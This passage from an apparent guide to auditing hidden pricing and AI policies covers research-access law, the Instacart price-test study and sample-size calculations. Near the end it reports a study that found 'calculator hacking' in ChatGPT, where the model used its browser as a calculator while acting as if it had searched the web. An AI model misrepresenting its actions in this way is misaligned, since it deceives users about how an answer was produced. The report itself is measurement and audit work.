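Christian Sandvig, whose 2014 paper set out the classic audit designs, sued the US government in 2016 with other researchers and a media company. Two of the researchers, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson, wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and job adverts. The sites banned false information, so the researchers feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

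The court in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) held that violating a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the CFAA. It then dismissed the case because the researchers no longer risked prosecution under that law. A trial court's decision does not bind other judges, but *Van Buren* considerably strengthened the court's reading of the CFAA a year later.

Opening a fake account can still breach a contract, and some lies are crimes for other reasons. In the United States, knowingly making a false statement to influence an insured bank's loan decision is a federal crime. An auditor of the fictional lender could ask what rate a borrower earning $25,000 would pay, but should not submit an application in the name of an invented person.

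Researchers in the EU also use fake accounts. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe using them to record everything that Instagram and TikTok sent to a user's device during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They argue that researchers can do this lawfully with public data. But a company may still close an account with a false identity, and a right to collect public data does not clearly include a right to use such an account.

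### The case for a safe harbour

Companies impose these restrictions because bots can overload a service, competitors can use outputs to train their own models, and a person trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot may look just like a safety researcher. Privacy is also a concern, since the Cambridge Analytica scandal began with an academic who collected Facebook data.

A *safe harbour* would protect researchers who follow agreed rules. In 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, asked Facebook to adopt one. US senators later proposed the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would protect researchers and journalists who collect certain data and take privacy precautions. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 version passed.

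In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for research on AI systems. A legal safe harbour would be a company's promise not to sue over good-faith research. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers from having their accounts suspended, which matters because a ban can end a project long before any lawsuit. Midjourney, an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after Southen showed that it could produce images very close to frames from films.

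Companies object that bad actors would pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that independent bodies such as universities could approve researchers in advance, or that companies could give reasons for each suspension and allow appeals. Advance approval deals better with impostors, but it could exclude an independent artist like Southen or members of a web forum who notice that their prices differ.

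The US Justice Department adopted a policy in 2022 of not prosecuting good-faith security research. A test for unequal loan quotes may not count as security research, and the policy does not stop companies from suing or banning anyone.

### Demanding an explanation of a decision

Under Article 15 of the EU's GDPR, people can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind a company's decision if it is fully automated and has a legal or similarly serious effect on them. This right covers an automated refusal of credit, but almost certainly not a chatbot's restaurant recommendations.

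In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it (case C-634/21). The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau and the subject of the crowdsourced OpenSCHUFA campaign. The court rejected SCHUFA's argument that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. Under that argument, neither would have had to explain much, because the bureau would have made no decision and the bank would not have known the formula.

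In February 2025 the Court described what an explanation must contain (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the customer could demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

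The Court also limited how companies can use trade secrets to refuse to explain a decision. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the customer's interest against the company's. National law cannot exclude trade secrets from access as a general rule. A judge may therefore see the formula while the customer and any auditor the customer is helping see only an explanation.

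Explanations of this kind are more useful when people pool them. Suppose the fictional lender operates in Austria and uses a fixed income cut-off. It tells Ana, who earns €28,000, that she would have got the lower rate at €31,000. The cut-off must then be above €28,000 but no higher than €31,000, a much narrower range than the test at two incomes could give. If another customer earns €33,000, matches Ana in every other respect and still gets the higher rate, the explanation was false or incomplete. The same check exposes the bouncer in Le Merrer and Trédan's example.

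### Requesting data under the Digital Services Act

The GDPR gives rights to the people whose data a company holds. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives rights to researchers themselves, but only for online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fictional lender would not be covered. Article 40 provides two routes:

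| | Article 40(4) | Article 40(12) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Vetted researchers at research organisations | Researchers who meet most of the same conditions, including those at non-profits |
| What they can get | Internal data | Data publicly accessible in the service's interface |
| Who decides | The regulator in the company's home country | The company, under the Commission's supervision |
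| Permitted purpose | Studying systemic risks in the EU and the measures against them | Studying systemic risks in the EU |

Systemic risks include threats to elections, public health and fundamental rights. Applicants on both routes must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and protect the data. A for-profit newspaper will probably not qualify.

**How vetting works.** Under Article 40(4), researchers apply through a national regulator and explain why they need the data. If the regulator in the company's home country approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, on the grounds that it does not have the data or that releasing it would endanger security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. The Commission adopted the detailed rules on 2 July 2025 (Agence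 Europe, *European Commission details procedures for researchers to access data from major platforms*), and they took effect that October.

This route has produced few results so far. AlgorithmWatch has obtained vetted access, which at least shows that a non-profit outside the universities can pass the vetting. It is using the access to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above search results, harm news sites by reducing their traffic. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites the project as an example of what researchers could now do with OpenAI.

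The route to public data has existed since 2023 and has produced more conflict. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, €40 million of it for obstructing researchers. Bekavac and Palmieri list four failures: X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, reviewed applications badly, tightly limited the amount and duration of access, and banned independent data collection in its terms.

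The decision also rejected several common excuses for restricting research. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, platforms cannot use prices to restrict research, turn researchers away for their affiliation or location, or ban scraping by contract. X's claim that the data was confidential was weak because, as Bekavac and Palmieri note, the company sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

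X then submitted a plan to comply. The European Commission announced on 16 July that it had accepted the plan and given X six months to carry it out (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster reviews and new terms that would no longer prohibit eligible researchers from scraping public data. An outside auditor will check the results. The board of national regulators had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit, and the Commission responded by clarifying several points that X must consider.

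Bekavac and Palmieri caution that X might still block researchers' software by technical means, because it has promised only to remove a prohibition on scraping.

Even a company that approves every applicant for research access can supply a poor record of what users saw. Bekavac and Palmieri measured this by searching Meta's and TikTok's official research tools for the posts their fake accounts had received.

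Meta's tool covers only accounts above a certain number of followers, which excluded 49.35% of the Instagram posts. On TikTok, between 17.7% and 23.3% of posts became inaccessible within weeks, and the rate was about twice as high for political content. TikTok's tool provided only 32 of the 186 data fields that the website sent to a user's browser. The missing fields included content moderation labels and markers showing that the platform had reduced a post's visibility.

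Those fields would be the most useful for inferring a hidden policy. A dataset that omits some suppressed posts and does not mark the rest would make a platform appear to interfere less than it does. Auditors who use official data should therefore compare at least a sample of it with what real users or test accounts received.

### What ChatGPT's designation changes

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, which include assessing systemic risks and giving researchers access to data. Because OpenAI's European business is based in Ireland, researchers' requests for internal data will go to the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

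It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation rests on the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function, and many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but they acknowledge that this is unsettled.

Article 40(12) also fits a chatbot less well than a social network. A post on X exists before a researcher looks for it, whereas ChatGPT writes an answer when somebody asks and usually shows it only to that person. Conversations users have published through a link are arguably public, and perhaps so are answers that anyone can get without logging in, but answers shaped by a person's memory profile are probably not.

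Internal data under Article 40(4) could therefore be more valuable. A vetted researcher might ask how often the router moved messages on a certain subject to another model, or when OpenAI changed the system prompt. Outsiders cannot learn either from donated conversations. OpenAI could object that such records are trade secrets, and the Irish regulator would then have to decide.

### Publishing the results

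In the best-known US case about publication, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in 2023. The non-profit had scraped posts from X and reported that the company left hateful ones online. X claimed breach of contract and violations of the CFAA, and sought compensation for the advertisers it had lost.

Judge Charles Breyer dismissed *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* (2024) and concluded that X wanted to punish CCDH for its speech. X had complained about scraping, but it demanded money for the effect of CCDH's reports on advertisers. It had not shown that the scraping itself damaged its systems.

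X appealed and called the dispute a "garden-variety contract- and tort-law case", as quoted in MediaPost's *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, one appeal judge questioned X's claim for damages and another doubted that CCDH could be liable for publishing true information, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group*. No decision had been reported by early December.

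Even a final victory for CCDH might not protect every auditor, because a company that could prove direct costs from scraping would have a stronger claim. In its *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Defendant* (2023), the ACLU argued more broadly that enforcing a scraping ban against researchers like CCDH violates California's public policy. X has tried to avoid having to prove damage. Since November 2024, its terms have set a charge of $15,000 for every million posts someone accesses in a day beyond the first million.

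US federal law expressly allows people to discover a trade secret by reverse engineering. EU law allows them to learn one by observing or testing a product available to the public, unless a valid contract forbids it.

The amount of data collected can still matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), competitors of an insurance software company used a bot to copy more than 43 million quotes from its public website. The US appeals court for the south-eastern states held that copying on this scale could misappropriate a trade secret even though anyone could look up a single quote. An auditor who publishes the pattern found in a few thousand quotes is in a very different position from a rival who copies the database, but should still avoid releasing enough data to replace the original service.

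In the EU, defamation law varies by country. A 2024 directive on abusive lawsuits against public participation lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay the costs, but it applies only to cases with a cross-border element. The auditor must make sure published examples do not identify donors or anyone mentioned in them.

### An example audit under both systems

Suppose a non-profit consumer group wants to know whether ChatGPT recommends more expensive loans to people whose past conversations suggest a low income. It plans to begin the study in February 2027 with 200 volunteers in California and 200 in Germany.

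| Step | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers donate their chat histories | Lawful with consent | Lawful with consent, explicit for sensitive data, plus a legal basis and safeguards for other people mentioned |
| Volunteers paste in an agreed question and send a screenshot | Low risk, although OpenAI might object to the purpose | Low risk, with GDPR duties for the screenshots |
| A browser extension sends the question and saves the answer | Probably not a crime if it acts for the volunteer, but likely to break the terms | Not a crime merely because it breaks the terms; protection under Article 40(12) is doubtful for private answers |
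| The group runs 40 fake accounts | Probably not a crime, but accounts may be closed | Much the same, with no clear protection for false identities |
| The group seeks data from OpenAI | Volunteers can request their own data; researchers have no general right | Volunteers can request their own data; researchers can apply under Article 40 |
| The group publishes its findings | Strong protection for true statements, but defending a lawsuit is expensive | Protection depends on national law, with extra safeguards in cross-border cases |

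The third step adds the most risk and is easy to change. There are only 400 volunteers and one question, so each volunteer can paste the question by hand, and the group loses little except convenience. The group could keep an extension that only records the answer, but a cautious lawyer might advise against even that, because OpenAI's terms restrict automated extraction.

Ana's legal right to an explanation is unlikely to help. ChatGPT recommends loans but doesn't decide who gets one, so its effect on each person is probably too small for the right to apply.

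A request under Article 40 must concern a systemic risk. The group could rely on discrimination or consumer protection, both of which the DSA counts among the fundamental rights at stake. The group could stay within the part of ChatGPT that the designation clearly covers by wording its question so that ChatGPT searches the web for current loan offers. The result would apply only to answers that use search, and the group would need a second question to learn about answers that don't.

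The group should use the fake accounts last. If OpenAI notices them and closes every account it connects with the group, as Facebook did to the New York researchers, the group will already have the volunteers' answers.

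## Comparing what users are shown at the same moment

In a synchronised test, many people look up the same item in the same store at the same minute, each from their own account. If they see different prices, a price change between visits cannot explain the gap, and neither can differences in store location or remaining stock.

The test holds the request, the date and most of the context constant, so a difference must come from the user or from chance. Small mistakes by volunteers can spoil the comparison. If one volunteer picks the 18-ounce box of Cheerios when everyone else picks the 8.9-ounce box, the resulting price difference has nothing to do with the hidden policy.

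### Control accounts

Users can be shown different things by chance, because a company's servers are briefly out of sync or because it is running an experiment. An auditor has to measure these chance differences before attributing a difference to who the user is.

Aniko Hannak and colleagues developed the usual method in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (2013). They had 200 people run Google searches through the researchers' own server. Whenever someone searched, the server sent the same query twice more from clean browsers with no history. These two browsers were the controls, and any difference between them was noise. The researchers subtracted it from the difference between the person and a control:

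effect of personalisation = difference(person, control) − difference(control, control)

On average, personalisation changed 11.7% of the results. Hannak and colleagues applied the method to shopping and travel sites in *Measuring Price Discrimination and Steering on E-commerce Web Sites* (2014). They concluded that Expedia and Hotels.com were running random experiments that steered some visitors towards more expensive hotels.

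The choice of control determines which noise the auditor measures. Repeating a request from one account shows how much the answer varies between requests. Comparing two new accounts with identical settings also reveals whether the system randomly assigns each account a price and keeps it fixed.

### The Instacart study

Instacart sells groceries online from other companies' stores. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers test prices on shoppers. The non-profits Consumer Reports, More Perfect Union (a newsroom) and Groundwork Collaborative (a think tank) investigated how this worked in practice.

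In September 2025, researchers ran five tests, each at a different store. Four took place over hour-long video calls, in which researchers helped volunteers put the same 18 to 20 products in their baskets. At the end, the volunteers took screenshots of the prices and left without buying anything. For the fifth test, volunteers sat together in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington, D.C. Their results looked the same as those from the other tests, so the shoppers' locations probably did not cause the variation in prices.

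In total, 437 people sent in prices, but the researchers analysed only 193 submissions, 179 from the online tests and 14 from the conference room. Many of the others lacked screenshots or showed the wrong product, quantity or store.

The five baskets together contained 96 products, and 74% of these (about 71) had more than one price. Some had five. A dozen Lucerne eggs at one Washington Safeway cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Among products with several prices, the gap between the lowest and highest averaged 13% and reached 23%.

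The gaps were smaller for whole baskets, because few shoppers got the highest or lowest price on everything. These are the lowest and highest totals that Groundwork Collaborative published for each store:

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton, Ohio | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul, Minnesota | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
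| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Another Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

These gaps average 6.3%. The researchers gave the average as about 7%, perhaps because their full data included totals they did not publish.

In November, 88 more volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers. They found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market.

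### Where the $1,200 came from

The most widely quoted result was that the price differences could cost a family about $1,200 a year. The researchers started with Instacart's estimate that groceries cost $363 a month for each member of a four-person household:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

$17,424 × 7% ≈ $1,220

This is the difference between a family that always gets the highest total and one that always gets the lowest, if both buy all their groceries through Instacart. A family that got high totals some weeks and low totals in others would lose much less. At the North Canton Target, about 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average shopper there paid about 2% more than the lowest total, or roughly $350 a year. The figure would probably be higher in Seattle, where only 8% of shoppers got the lowest total.

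Neither calculation measures how much the experiments added to anyone's bill, because nobody outside the companies knows what the prices would have been otherwise. At the Seattle Safeway, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for Wheat Thins, $4.89, and the rest saw $4.69, $4.31 or $3.99. If $4.89 was the normal price, the experiment gave 38% of shoppers a discount.

### Random prices or personal prices

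The study showed that outputs vary between users, which is the first of the four levels of claim, but not why they vary. Instacart told the researchers that it assigned customers to price groups at random, "by product category and location", and used no personal or demographic data.

The researchers looked for personal pricing by comparing the average prices seen by shoppers who differed in age, race, gender, income and how often they used Instacart. They tested each trait separately, then all of them together in a regression, which estimates each trait's effect while holding the others constant. The differences were small and not statistically significant.

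This result makes a large effect of age or income unlikely, but a sample of 193 people could miss a small one. The researchers did not ask the Safeway shoppers how often they used Instacart, so the analysis of usage frequency covered only the two Target stores. They could test only what volunteers reported about themselves, but Instacart may also know which brands a person buys and whether they wait for discounts.

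At the Saint Paul Target, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for each product. If Instacart had drawn each price separately for each shopper, hardly any two baskets would have matched, so something must have linked the prices within a basket.

Instacart's account could explain this. If Instacart divides the products into three categories and randomly picks one of two price levels for each, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible price combinations, close to the number of groups in Saint Paul. But a rule that sorted customers into seven types by their shopping habits would produce similar groups.

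One shopper had the lowest total in the test but the highest prices for peanut butter and baby carrots. This is evidence against Instacart charging some people more for everything, but it could still be charging people more for the products they are least likely to give up.

In their presentation *Same Cart Different Price*, Gardner and Gedye (2026), two members of the investigating groups, challenged Instacart's account. They pointed out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight describe using purchase history, age, gender and income, and that Instacart gets data from two large data brokers. Instacart replied that the patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality". Although the patents are good evidence that the companies considered using such data, they only weakly support the claim that Instacart used it in a particular test.

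### Which data would settle it

Each online volunteer signed up for only one test, so the researchers could not follow them from test to test to see whether the same people kept getting high prices.

Imagine that 100 shoppers take part in two tests, one of cereal and one of pasta a week later. Half are frequent customers and half are new. In each test, half of the shoppers see a higher price. Three possible rules would give these results, on average:

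| Rule | Higher price in both tests | In one test | In neither | Frequent customers among the 50 who saw the higher cereal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new random draw for each test | 25 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| One random draw per account, kept for both tests | 50 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Frequent customers pay more | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If the same 50 people see the higher price both times, Instacart is not making a new random draw for each test. But it could still have made one draw and kept the result, so the auditor also needs to compare the shoppers' traits across the price groups. If all 50 are frequent customers, Instacart almost certainly did not choose them at random.

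The comparison fails if the auditor has not recorded the trait that matters. Suppose the rule charges more to people who rarely use coupons, and that frequent and new customers use coupons equally often. About 25 of the 50 people who see the higher price will then be frequent customers, as they would be if a lottery set the prices. This is an identifiability problem, so recruiting more shoppers would not solve it.

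Paired control accounts can get around this problem. The auditor creates two new accounts with the same details and no history, then looks up the same product from both at the same moment. A fixed rule based on personal traits should give both accounts the same price, whichever traits it uses, while a lottery would often give them different prices. If prices were drawn at random in the proportions the Seattle shoppers saw for Wheat Thins, the two accounts would get different prices 55% of the time, or in about 11 of 20 pairs. If none of the 20 pairs differed, the auditor could reject the idea that prices are assigned to accounts by lottery.

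Even this test can miss a lottery. A company might run the lottery by device or household, so that both accounts in a pair always get the same result. It might also choose which customers enter an experiment by their traits and then draw their prices at random, in which case new accounts might never enter.

The most direct evidence would be Instacart's own record of who was in each experiment and how the software assigned their prices. Only Instacart, or an authority that can demand its records, could supply it.

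### How the companies responded

Instacart at first defended the tests as "limited, short-term, and randomized". It said that only 10 retail partners used them and that most customers saw the standard price. It also compared them to the price tests that retailers have long run in physical stores.

Gardner and Gedye countered that 92% of shoppers had paid more than the lowest price. That figure matches only the Seattle test; in Saint Paul, the share was about three quarters. It also doesn't contradict Instacart's claim, because the standard price may not be the lowest.

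The investigation exposed a problem with Instacart's claim that retailers set their own prices. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart and did not tell it what to charge. Instacart then acknowledged that it copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and had been running its own tests of how large that charge should be. Safeway, Costco and Kroger did not answer questions about the experiments, and Sprouts declined to comment.

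The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests immediately. It acknowledged that the tests had fallen short of some customers' expectations but maintained that it had never based them on personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. According to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the company had offered the service to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers it had affected.

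Instacart now promises that two families who shop for the same items at the same time, from the same store, will see the same prices. Anyone with enough volunteers can check this by repeating the synchronised test.

Instacart's promise to stop price tests does not cover promotions. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart said retailers and brands could still test different discounts on different customers. It had already said that brands may use "behavioral data" to decide on discounts, so personal data may matter more in promotions than it did in the price tests.

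In the September tests, every shopper at one Washington Safeway saw Heinz ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59, depending on the shopper. A repeat test should therefore record the original price and any coupons as well as the price to pay.

### What regulators have done since

No regulator had announced a finding about the price tests by late October 2026. Instacart agreed in December 2025 to pay $60 million in an FTC case, but that case concerned its advertising of free delivery and its membership programme.

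Several authorities have asked for the information that the volunteers could not collect. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart to explain how it chose customers for the experiments (Godoy, 2026, *New York AG Demands Instacart Hand Over Information About Price Tests*). A New York law requires companies to disclose clearly when they use personal data to set prices, and the attorney general objected that Instacart's disclosures were hidden behind fine print. Instacart said it complied with the law.

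In March, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked Instacart for documents on how consumer data affects the prices it shows for the same product. Its letter cited the 23% gap as part of an inquiry into "surveillance pricing", which means basing prices on a profile of the individual customer. However, the study had not shown that Instacart used such profiles.

On 19 August the FTC proposed a policy statement warning that companies may break the law if they use personal data to set prices without telling customers. Hong (2026), in *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'*, quotes the FTC's chairman as saying that the agency lacks the power to ban such pricing in all circumstances. A random price test that uses no personal data would seem to fall outside the proposal, so the difference between random and personalized pricing, which the volunteers could not detect,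 may have legal consequences.

In October, the FTC ordered Instacart, Target and seven other companies to describe the data, tools and procedures they use to set prices. James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*, reports that each company has 45 days to respond and that the FTC can ask a court to enforce the orders. The orders are part of a general market study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. The FTC has not announced when it will publish the results.

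## How many users and interactions are needed

The Instacart study's 193 shoppers were too few to rule out small price gaps between demographic groups. An auditor can work out in advance how small a gap a sample could reveal. This depends on *power*, the chance that the audit detects a gap of a given size. *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) points out that any two of sample size, gap size and power determine the third.

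### Comparing two rates

An auditor who compares two groups can announce a gap that is only chance, or miss one that is real. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of the first mistake (the significance level) and a 20% risk of the second (80% power). To find how many independent observations each group needs, add up the chance variation in the two groups, divide by the square of the gap, and multiply by a constant that reflects the two accepted risks:

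n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The normal-curve values z₁ = 1.96 and z₂ = 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, and give a constant of about 7.85.

- Telling 20% from 30% takes 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.10² ≈ 290 observations per group.
- Telling 2% from 3% takes 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) / 0.01² ≈ 3,800 per group.

Published tables differ slightly because they use different approximations. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 295 for the first case.

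Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample. If the Instacart researchers had split their 193 shoppers into two groups of about 96 and compared how many in each saw a high price, they would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 40% and 60%. To have the same chance of detecting a gap between 45% and 55%, they would have needed about 390 shoppers per group.

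*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) proves that, over a wide range of cases, an auditor who can only sample from outside needs a number of observations proportional to 1/g², where g is the gap to detect. If the company cooperates and lets the auditor control the random numbers that generate the test cases, the required number of observations falls to the order of 1/g. For a gap of one percentage point, that means 100 observations instead of 10,000, before multiplying by constants.

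There is an exception when the hidden policy sometimes produces an output that the advertised policy almost never would. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, studied companies that resell access to language models and may secretly send some requests to a cheaper model. Their audit asks for random numbers, because each model has its own habits when it tries to be random. Some replies are *tells*, meaning that the advertised model would hardly ever give them. The number of queries needed is the logarithm of one over the accepted chance of a miss, divided by the share of requests diverted and by the share of the cheaper model's replies that are tells:

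n = ln(1/δ) / (ε × q)

If the reseller diverts 10% of requests, half of the cheaper model's replies are tells, and the auditor accepts a 5% chance of a miss, then the auditor needs n = 3.0 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 60 replies. Halving the diverted share only doubles the number of replies needed.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on real replies from 17 models, which they mixed to imitate a dishonest reseller. It typically took about 64 queries to separate honest services from ones that diverted 5% of requests, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%. Those figures come from a measure of how well the method ranks services. For the stricter yes-or-no test, halving the diverted share did quadruple the number of queries needed. With 80 queries, that test caught 30% diversion 85% of the time and wrongly accused honest services 1.7% of the time. These rates exclude 54 of 272 pairs of models that the researchers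 considered too alike to distinguish.

### Repeated observations of one user

The formula for comparing two rates assumes independent observations, but a user's interactions tend to resemble each other because they share an account, a memory profile and often a subject. Multiplying the sample size by the *design effect* corrects for this. The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per user and ρ is the correlation between observations from the same user.

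To see why, take m observations of one user, each with variance σ², and let r be the correlation between any two. The variance of their sum consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ²:

mσ² + m(m − 1)rσ² = mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

Independent observations would have a total variance of mσ², so the design effect is 1 + (m − 1)r. With m = 50 interactions per user and a correlation of r = 0.1, it is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9. The 3,800 observations needed in each group to tell 2% from 3% therefore become about 22,500 interactions from about 450 users.

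| Interactions per user | Users per group | Interactions per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,820 | 3,820 |
| 5 | 1,070 | 5,350 |
| 10 | 730 | 7,260 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,550 |
| 200 | 400 | 79,900 |

If the correlation between a user's interactions is 0.1, going from 1 interaction per user to 10 reduces the number of users needed per group by more than 3,000, while going from 50 to 200 reduces it by only about 50. A user with m interactions provides as much information as m / [1 + (m − 1)r] independent observations, where r is the correlation. This number can never exceed 1/r, or 10 in this case, so the auditor would need about 380 users per group even with unlimited interactions from each.

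A small panel may therefore be unable to answer a question however long its members keep records. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that five clusters per group cannot give 80% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation if the correlation within clusters is above 0.079, even with infinitely many observations in each cluster. In an audit, each user is a cluster, so the 258 drivers who pooled their Uber records count as 258 clusters however many trips they made.

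The correlation between observations from the same user has to be estimated from a pilot. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most values between 0 and 0.20, but those are for groups of students, and a hidden policy can make the correlation much higher. If a shop randomly assigns each account a price for a product and never changes it, the correlation is 1, and 50 observations of that price from one account provide no more information than one.

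Users also differ greatly in how much they contribute. The same guide suggests using the average number of observations per user when users contribute similar amounts, and the maximum as a cautious choice when they do not. Donated histories vary so much that using the maximum would give absurd results, so it is simpler to draw at most, say, 20 conversations from each person.

*After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) treated each participant as a single observation when testing whether people preferred a personalised assistant's replies, although each person made several choices. The researchers calculated that 32 people would be enough to distinguish a 74% preference from an even split, and recruited 34. The observed preference was 62%, which would have taken about 134 people to detect reliably.

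Correlation helps the auditor when each user can experience both conditions. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a phrase in the request raises the rate of some answer from 2% to 3%. If every user sends 25 requests with the phrase and 25 without it, each user's general tendency to get that answer cancels out of the comparison. About 140 users in total would then be enough, compared with 900 split between two separate groups, provided the phrase affects all users similarly. This doesn't work for attributes that a volunteer can't switch on and off, such as age or income history.

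### Behaviour that rarely happens

For rare behaviour, the first question is whether the auditor will see it at all. The chance of missing an event in every one of n independent observations is the chance of missing it once, multiplied by itself n times:

P(no sighting) = (1 − q)ⁿ

where q is the event's probability. For an event of 1 in 10,000, this falls to 5% at n ≈ 30,000. An auditor who collects 10,000 observations still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing.

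The same formula gives an upper bound on how common a behavior is when the auditor observes no cases of it. Setting (1 − q)ⁿ to 0.05 and solving for q gives roughly 3/n. If none of 1,200 loan quotes contains a hidden fee, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 400 do. The bound for a subgroup depends on the subgroup's size, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug trials. If only 60 of the 1,200 quotes went to pensioners, the bound for pensioners is 1 in 20.

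*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see "zero events" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If volunteers recognise a hidden fee only half the time, the auditor needs twice as many quotes to compensate.

**Policies that apply only to certain users.** Suppose a chatbot restricts 1% of accounts and gives those accounts evasive answers 5% of the time. Across all users, 1 answer in 2,000 is evasive, so about 6,000 observations should give a 95% chance of seeing at least one evasive answer if each observation comes from a different person. If they come from 30 people with 200 answers each, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the 30 has a restricted account, and in that case more answers from them would not help. The auditor needs about 300 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one restricted account, and then enough answers from each user to see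 the effect.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured rates of misbehaviour in ChatGPT from inside OpenAI. In real conversations with GPT-5.4, automated graders found disallowed self-harm content in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. They found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, in 35.2 of every 100,000. At these rates, an outsider would need about 81,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of the self-harm content, and about 8,500 for calculator hacking.

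Karnam and colleagues collected 825,000 turns from 300 people who donated their ChatGPT histories. Those turns span three years and many models, which leaves fewer for studying any one model. And a rule that affects fewer than 1% of accounts could easily affect none of the 300 users.

Williams and colleagues also worked out beforehand how rare a new type of misbehaviour could be before they risked missing it:

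- They would examine about 700,000 conversations.
- They assumed that their audit would notice any type that appeared at least ten times, and that there would be at most ten new types.
- To keep the total risk of a miss at 5%, they allowed 0.5% for each type.

A behaviour must occur about 20 times on average before the chance of seeing it fewer than ten times falls to 0.5%. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives a threshold of 0.00286%, or about 1 in 35,000. The audit found no new type of behaviour. The weakest assumption is that the audit never overlooks anything that appears ten times. The main evidence for this is that it would have caught calculator hacking in an earlier model.

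Outsiders can use part of OpenAI's method, which was to have a new model write the next reply in old conversations. When Williams and colleagues used 100,000 public WildChat conversations in place of private ones, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one. It does not help with extremely rare events, because a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing among a million.

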